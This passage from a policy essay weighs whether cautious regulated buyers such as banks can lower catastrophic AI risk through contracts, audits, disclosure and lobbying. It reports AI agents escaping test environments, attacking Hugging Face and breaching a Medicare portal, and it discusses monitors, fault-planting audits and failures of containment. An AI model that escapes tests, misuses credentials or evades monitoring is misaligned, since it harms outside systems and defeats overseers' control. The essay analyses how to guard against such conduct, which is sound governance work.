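Even if less of the catastrophic risk arises inside developers, that would barely strengthen the hopeful argument about cautious buyers, because most of the outside dangers also bypass regulated buyers. For example, an attacker can misuse a model without a bank's permission. The main exception is the slow transfer of authority to AI that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, since banks, hospitals and governments would have to take part.

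| Pathway to catastrophe | Where it arises | Whether a regulated buyer's restriction touches it |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned agent corrupts the training or testing of its successor | Inside the developer | No, unless the buyer's demands change the shared model and the change carries over to research |
| An agent in a test attacks outside systems | Inside the developer, or at a contractor or government tester | No, though the buyer's own security may limit the damage if it is the target |
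| Insiders use a powerful model to take power | Inside the developer | No, and a more obedient model could make it easier |
| A thief steals a model's weights | Inside the developer, then wherever the thief runs the model | Barely; a vendor review may ask about security in general |
| Someone uses a hosted model for a cyber or biological attack | Outside, through the developer's product | Only if the attacker uses the buyer's own account |
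| Someone misuses an open-weight model, or an agent running on one keeps itself going | Outside any developer's control | No, and caution about data may slightly increase demand for such models |
| A failure spreads among many owners' agents | Outside, after release | Partly; the buyer can limit its own agents and block others from its systems |
| Institutions gradually hand their authority to AI | Outside, across the economy | Yes, directly, for as long as the buyer keeps people in charge |

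## Indirect ways enterprise caution could still lower catastrophic risk

A bank's approval rules have little effect on most dangers that arise inside an AI developer. The bank could still influence the developer through the tools it pays for, the suppliers it drops, the questions its lawyers ask and the laws it supports. Six indirect channels of this kind could lower catastrophic risk, and three could raise it.

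### Safety tools built for customers

Regulated buyers pay for logs, permission systems and review software, and a developer that has built these for customers can use them on its own agents at little extra cost. Demand for these tools will probably grow. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says that regulators, insurers and customers are increasingly likely to ask who authorised an agent's action and what logs exist. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents needs such tools anyway, so customer demand may only improve them. A developer with good monitoring can also become more willing to give its agents longer jobs. The overall effect on risk is probably helpful but small.

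### Customers who punish a developer

A developer that expects to lose customers after an internal accident has a financial reason to prevent one. After OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, several American banks reacted, mainly by restricting their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They limited how long agents can keep working, moved passwords and records out of the agents' reach, and made plans to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. One person told Reuters that the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models, which would cost developers some sales. Customers may also have left or renegotiated quietly, since companies rarely publicise a dispute with a supplier.

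The American government kept buying from OpenAI after the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in early August, weeks after one of them took part in the attack, as Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. On 10 September, OpenAI and the government agreed to a new deal for ChatGPT that runs through 2028. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, notes that the price now depends on consumption, so OpenAI will earn more as agencies use ChatGPT more. The deal doesn't prove that the government would overlook an attack on itself, because the news that OpenAI's models may have gone after government websites came two weeks later, in DiMolfetta's *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (2026).

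OpenAI's enterprise business doubled in the third quarter, when the attack became public, so any punishment by customers was too small to stop its growth. Even a noticeable boycott would have cost little relative to OpenAI's existing losses. If regulated buyers supply 10% of its revenue and 25% of them had left for the whole quarter, OpenAI would have lost about $250 million in sales, compared with an operating loss of about $10.9 billion that quarter.

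Others have put more visible pressure on OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing it over the attack, which allegedly involved 700 agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). OpenAI paused training for two weeks because of its own safety framework, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

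Customers' anger has therefore probably lowered the risk only slightly. It could matter much more after an incident that harmed a bank's depositors, because the bank would then have to answer to its regulator for choosing that supplier.

### Contracts that ask about internal agents

Ordinary vendor questionnaires have no section on a supplier's research agents, but some lawyers now recommend asking about them. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, Kohel advises companies to find out how an AI supplier isolates its tests from the internet, monitors its agents' use of tools and stops an agent that misbehaves. Kohel also recommends a warranty that tests run in contained, audited environments, and notice within 24 to 48 hours if an agent gets out.

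Kohel also suggests a higher limit on the supplier's liability for such failures. Suppliers usually cap their liability at twelve months' fees, so a bank that pays $10 million a year could recover no more than $10 million, however much damage the agent did. All of this is advice from a law firm that sells contract work and isn't evidence that contracts have changed.

The US government recently chose to exclude contractors' internal use of AI from its new AI contract terms by default. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, issued the terms in the autumn of 2026, after more than 75 comments and criticism from industry. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that they apply only to AI the government is buying, and don't cover internal use unless the government gets access to the tool or the contracting officer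 decides otherwise. GSA probably had ordinary contractors in mind, such as a consultancy that drafts reports with a chatbot, but the exclusion would also cover a frontier developer's research agents.

GSA obtained strong terms for the product itself. A contractor must report any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails within seven days, and the government can suspend use of the model at any time. A large buyer can evidently obtain such terms, and the contracting officer could use their discretion to extend them to the agents a developer uses internally.

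A bank that wanted to ask about a developer's internal models could start from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, in which Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the information they think developers should provide. The list includes the kinds of work internal models do, how long they run without human direction, and the share of changes to training software that a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues define an internal model by the work it does, whether or not outsiders can buy it. This definition matters in a contract because a clause limited to unreleased models would stop covering a model the day it went on sale, even if the model was still helping to train its successor.

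Pistillo and colleagues add that developers should list the decisions they reserve for people. A clause that combines these ideas with Kohel's notice period might read:

> **Internal use of AI agents**
>
> 1. An "internal agent" is any AI system, whether or not it is on sale, that the Supplier uses to build, train, test or monitor its own AI models or to maintain the systems that run them.
> 2. The Supplier shall keep a list of decisions that only a named employee may approve. The list shall include starting a training run above an agreed size, deploying a new model internally or externally, and reducing the monitoring of internal agents.
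> 3. Every 90 days, the Supplier shall tell the Customer what kinds of work internal agents do, how long they typically run without human direction, and what share of changes to its training software a qualified person reviews.
> 4. The Supplier shall notify the Customer's named contact within 48 hours of learning that an internal agent has escaped a test environment, used credentials without permission, disabled its monitoring or made a decision reserved under paragraph 2.
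> 5. Each year, an independent auditor acceptable to both parties shall test the Supplier's compliance and report the conclusions to the Customer. The parties shall agree on the scope of the audit in advance, and the Supplier may not narrow it during the audit.
> 6. If the Supplier breaches this clause, the Customer may suspend its use of the service or end this agreement without penalty.

The 48-hour notice period in paragraph 4 would have brought news of the Medicare breach about four weeks earlier, if the affected agency had been a customer with such a clause. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an agent breached the Australian portal on 19 June and that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. The notice period wouldn't have shortened the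 nearly eight weeks before OpenAI documented the breach.

### What a buyer could verify

A bank could check a few of these promises on its own. It would know whether the quarterly summaries arrived, whether they matched the developer's public statements, and whether the developer had told it about incidents that later reached the press. It couldn't tell whether a person had approved each large training run, or had reviewed it closely first.

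An auditor could check by planting faults. Pistillo and colleagues propose hiding deliberate flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, among agents' ordinary work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security runs a similar test by showing fake weapons on the X-ray screens of staff screening real bags. Auditors could also test approvals by submitting flawed proposals and counting how many the responsible person rejects.

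The number of planted flaws determines how much such a test can prove. If reviewers miss a share m of all flaws, the chance that they catch every one of n planted flaws is (1 − m)^n. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below m, an auditor therefore needs a perfect result on

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

flaws. That comes to 59 flaws for a miss rate of 5% and 299 for a miss rate of 1%. The result would still be somewhat flattering, because reviewers are more careful when they suspect a test. Outside testers have planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

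Outsiders can find weaknesses when a developer gives them access. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But the developer can also limit what outsiders see or publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of its research. Paragraph 5 therefore fixes the audit's scope in advance.

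Banks are also familiar with internal auditors, who work inside a company but report to its board. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Model audits test dangerous abilities most directly, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Developers were releasing a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual model audit would not keep up.

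Audits of logging, access controls and monitoring would suit a customer's contract clause better, because these systems change more slowly than models do, and Gomez and colleagues think auditors with ordinary IT and security skills could do much of the work. An internal auditor could also see material that a developer would never show a bank. But the auditor serves the developer's board, so a customer would learn only what the developer agreed to pass on.

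Contract terms probably do almost nothing to lower the risk at present, because few buyers are likely to have them. They could have a moderate effect if most large customers insisted on the same ones. Even then, the clause above would give customers notice of an accident and a way out of the contract, but the developer would still decide how much its agents may do.

### Disclosure to investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed its plan for AI that improves AI and how close it might be to its own safety threshold. Investors care about an internal accident partly because it might reduce sales, so customers' caution makes it harder for a company to argue that the accident was too minor to report.

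Many dangerous events would still be too small to interest investors. The Medicare breach exposed no patient records, according to OpenAI, and a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue could reasonably conclude that the breach didn't affect its value. The broad warnings in a prospectus also make it hard to tell present dangers from remote ones.

OpenAI was a privately held company when it published its detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how other AI executives pressed OpenAI for answers, and OpenAI promised a technical report at that time. Regulated buyers may have asked privately, but the visible pressure came from within the AI industry.

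Disclosure could also increase risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer revealed that it had shifted a large amount of computing power to internal work, its competitors might feel they had to speed up their own automated research. They would prefer that developers give such figures confidentially to regulators or trusted outsiders. Disclosure through a share listing can't easily be confidential, because listed companies have to inform all investors at once. On balance, listings probably lower catastrophic risk a little, mostly by giving legislators and researchers better information. Much of this benefit would remain even if banks were reckless.

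### Suppliers of bounded systems

Demand from hospitals and banks could sustain companies that sell narrow tools, such as software that only reads scans or checks insurance claims. If governments later wanted to restrict open-ended agents, these companies could supply a working alternative, which would make the restriction less costly and easier to pass.

Money spent on a narrow tool often reaches a frontier developer anyway, because many suppliers rent frontier developers' models. If a supplier spends 30% of its revenue on Claude, a cautious hospital that buys from it still helps fund Anthropic's research. Frontier developers could also sell narrow tools themselves. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some people want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, with outsiders getting access through products for enterprise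 work, science and mathematics. A hospital that bought one of these bounded products would also be paying for the unbounded model behind it.

This channel is probably helpful but very small. It would be larger if buyers chose suppliers that train their own modest models, as customer service teams may do when they want a cheap, fast model.

### Support for laws that reach developers

Banks and insurers have experienced lobbyists and a reason to want developers regulated, because they are responsible to their own customers when a supplier's AI fails. A law could apply to every developer in a country, including those with few regulated customers.

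The Medicare breach shows how an internal accident can create support for a law. Information Age reports that it led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the Australian government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. But the government was reacting as a victim, and caution among customers or suppliers had little to do with its response. An Australian law might also have limited power over research in California.

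Regulated firms might well prefer a different law. A bank gains most from rules that make developers pay for faulty products, and those rules could exclude research clusters. The bank might even oppose a broad AI safety law because it fears supervisors would apply the same duties to banks.

Lobbying by regulated firms for a strong law is the channel with the greatest potential, but it is unlikely to achieve much soon. Suppose it raised the chance of such a law by two percentage points, and the law would cut the risk from developers' internal use of agents by a quarter. The expected reduction in risk would be half a percent. If lobbying raised the chance by 20 points, which is conceivable after a serious accident, the expected reduction would be 5%.

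### How caution could raise the risk

Buyers that are slow to adopt new models could widen the gap between what developers use and what the public uses. Outside customers find faults that a developer's own staff overlook, and legislators may not take an ability seriously until they have seen it. If banks wait longer to adopt each model, as the chilling effect in Reuters' account suggests, developers and legislators will learn some of this later. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so plenty of other customers try new ones quickly, and caution probably adds very little to the gap.

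The gap has grown for other reasons. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want to stop training new models.

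People at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers training and its own use of models. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

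Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from renting it and competitors from copying its abilities by collecting its answers. But the model would still have access to the developer's research, where a misaligned agent could do the most damage, and fewer outsiders would be able to study it. An internal-only policy could therefore raise or lower the total risk. It looks most dangerous if the developer uses the model to speed up research as much as possible, and much less dangerous if the developer slows down while it works on ways to control the model.

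In this debate, the reason for keeping models internal is safety rather than customer caution, but customers could still affect a close decision. For example, an hour on a group of chips might earn $100 when the developer rents the model to customers and be worth $90 when its own agents use the chips for research. Releasing the model is then the better choice, but if customers demand audits and heavy liability that cost the developer $15 an hour, research becomes the better use. These figures are invented, and most developers want both revenue and research, but strict terms that apply only to released models would push developers toward internal research. A clause that also covers internal agents would have less of this effect, because a developer that kept some customers couldn't avoid it by using more of its chips internally.

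Caution could also move sales to less careful buyers, such as a startup that uses the computing power a bank doesn't. Suppose banks account for 15% of agents' working hours and have one serious accident per million hours, while other customers have three. If banks gave up a third of their hours and other customers took them, total accidents would rise by less than 4%. Most of the additional accidents would be ordinary ones, such as lost data, so the effect on catastrophic risk would be even smaller.

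Cautious buyers may move to suppliers with fewer safeguards. During the attack on Hugging Face, hosted AI models repeatedly refused to help investigators because their filters wrongly flagged the attack logs as malicious requests. Kohel recounts that the investigators had to run an open-weight model on their own computers, and now advises companies to keep a similar fallback ready. This is sensible for each company, but it slightly increases demand for models that no developer can recall. GSA's terms may partly discourage this in government because, according to Will, models with only their weights published get no exemption from rules on foreign control.

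### Which channels need buyers to act together

| Channel | Effect on catastrophic risk | Likely size | Do buyers need to act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tools built for customers | Lowers it | Small | No |
| Customers punish a developer | Lowers it | Small so far | Yes, except for the very largest customers |
| Contracts cover internal agents | Lowers it | Almost none now, moderate if the terms became standard | Yes |
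| Share listings force disclosure | Lowers it | Small | No, because investors and regulators do most of the work |
| Suppliers of bounded systems survive | Lowers it | Very small | No |
| Regulated firms support laws | Lowers it | Small now, large if a strong law passed | Yes |
| The gap between internal and public models widens | Raises it | Very small | No |
| Developers keep strong models internal | Could raise or lower it | Small | No, but strict terms on released models would add to it if many buyers adopted them |
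| Sales move to less careful buyers | Raises it | Very small | No, but a joint withdrawal would add to it |

A single bank is too small a customer to expect an audit of a developer's research cluster, and the developer couldn't admit a separate auditor for each of its thousands of large customers. One shared audit would be much more practical. If it cost $5 million a year and 250 customers split the bill equally, each would pay $20,000.

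The payments industry did something similar in 2004, when the major card networks combined their separate security rules into a single standard for businesses that handle card data. A shop that ignores the standard can face fines or lose the ability to take cards. No single shop's customers could have imposed such a standard, but the networks could because they controlled card payments, which every shop needed.

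Banks don't have that kind of control over frontier developers, though a financial supervisor could give them some by expecting every bank to ask developers the same questions. A shared questionnaire is safer than a joint boycott. A boycott might break competition law, and it would leave more computing power for other customers or for the developer's own agents.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have the most influence over Anthropic's contracts, since nearly half of its revenue passes through their marketplaces. If all three required an audit of a developer's internal agents before listing its models, Anthropic would find it very hard to refuse. They have little reason to do this, because they profit from selling Claude, and Google would have to accept the same audit of its own research.
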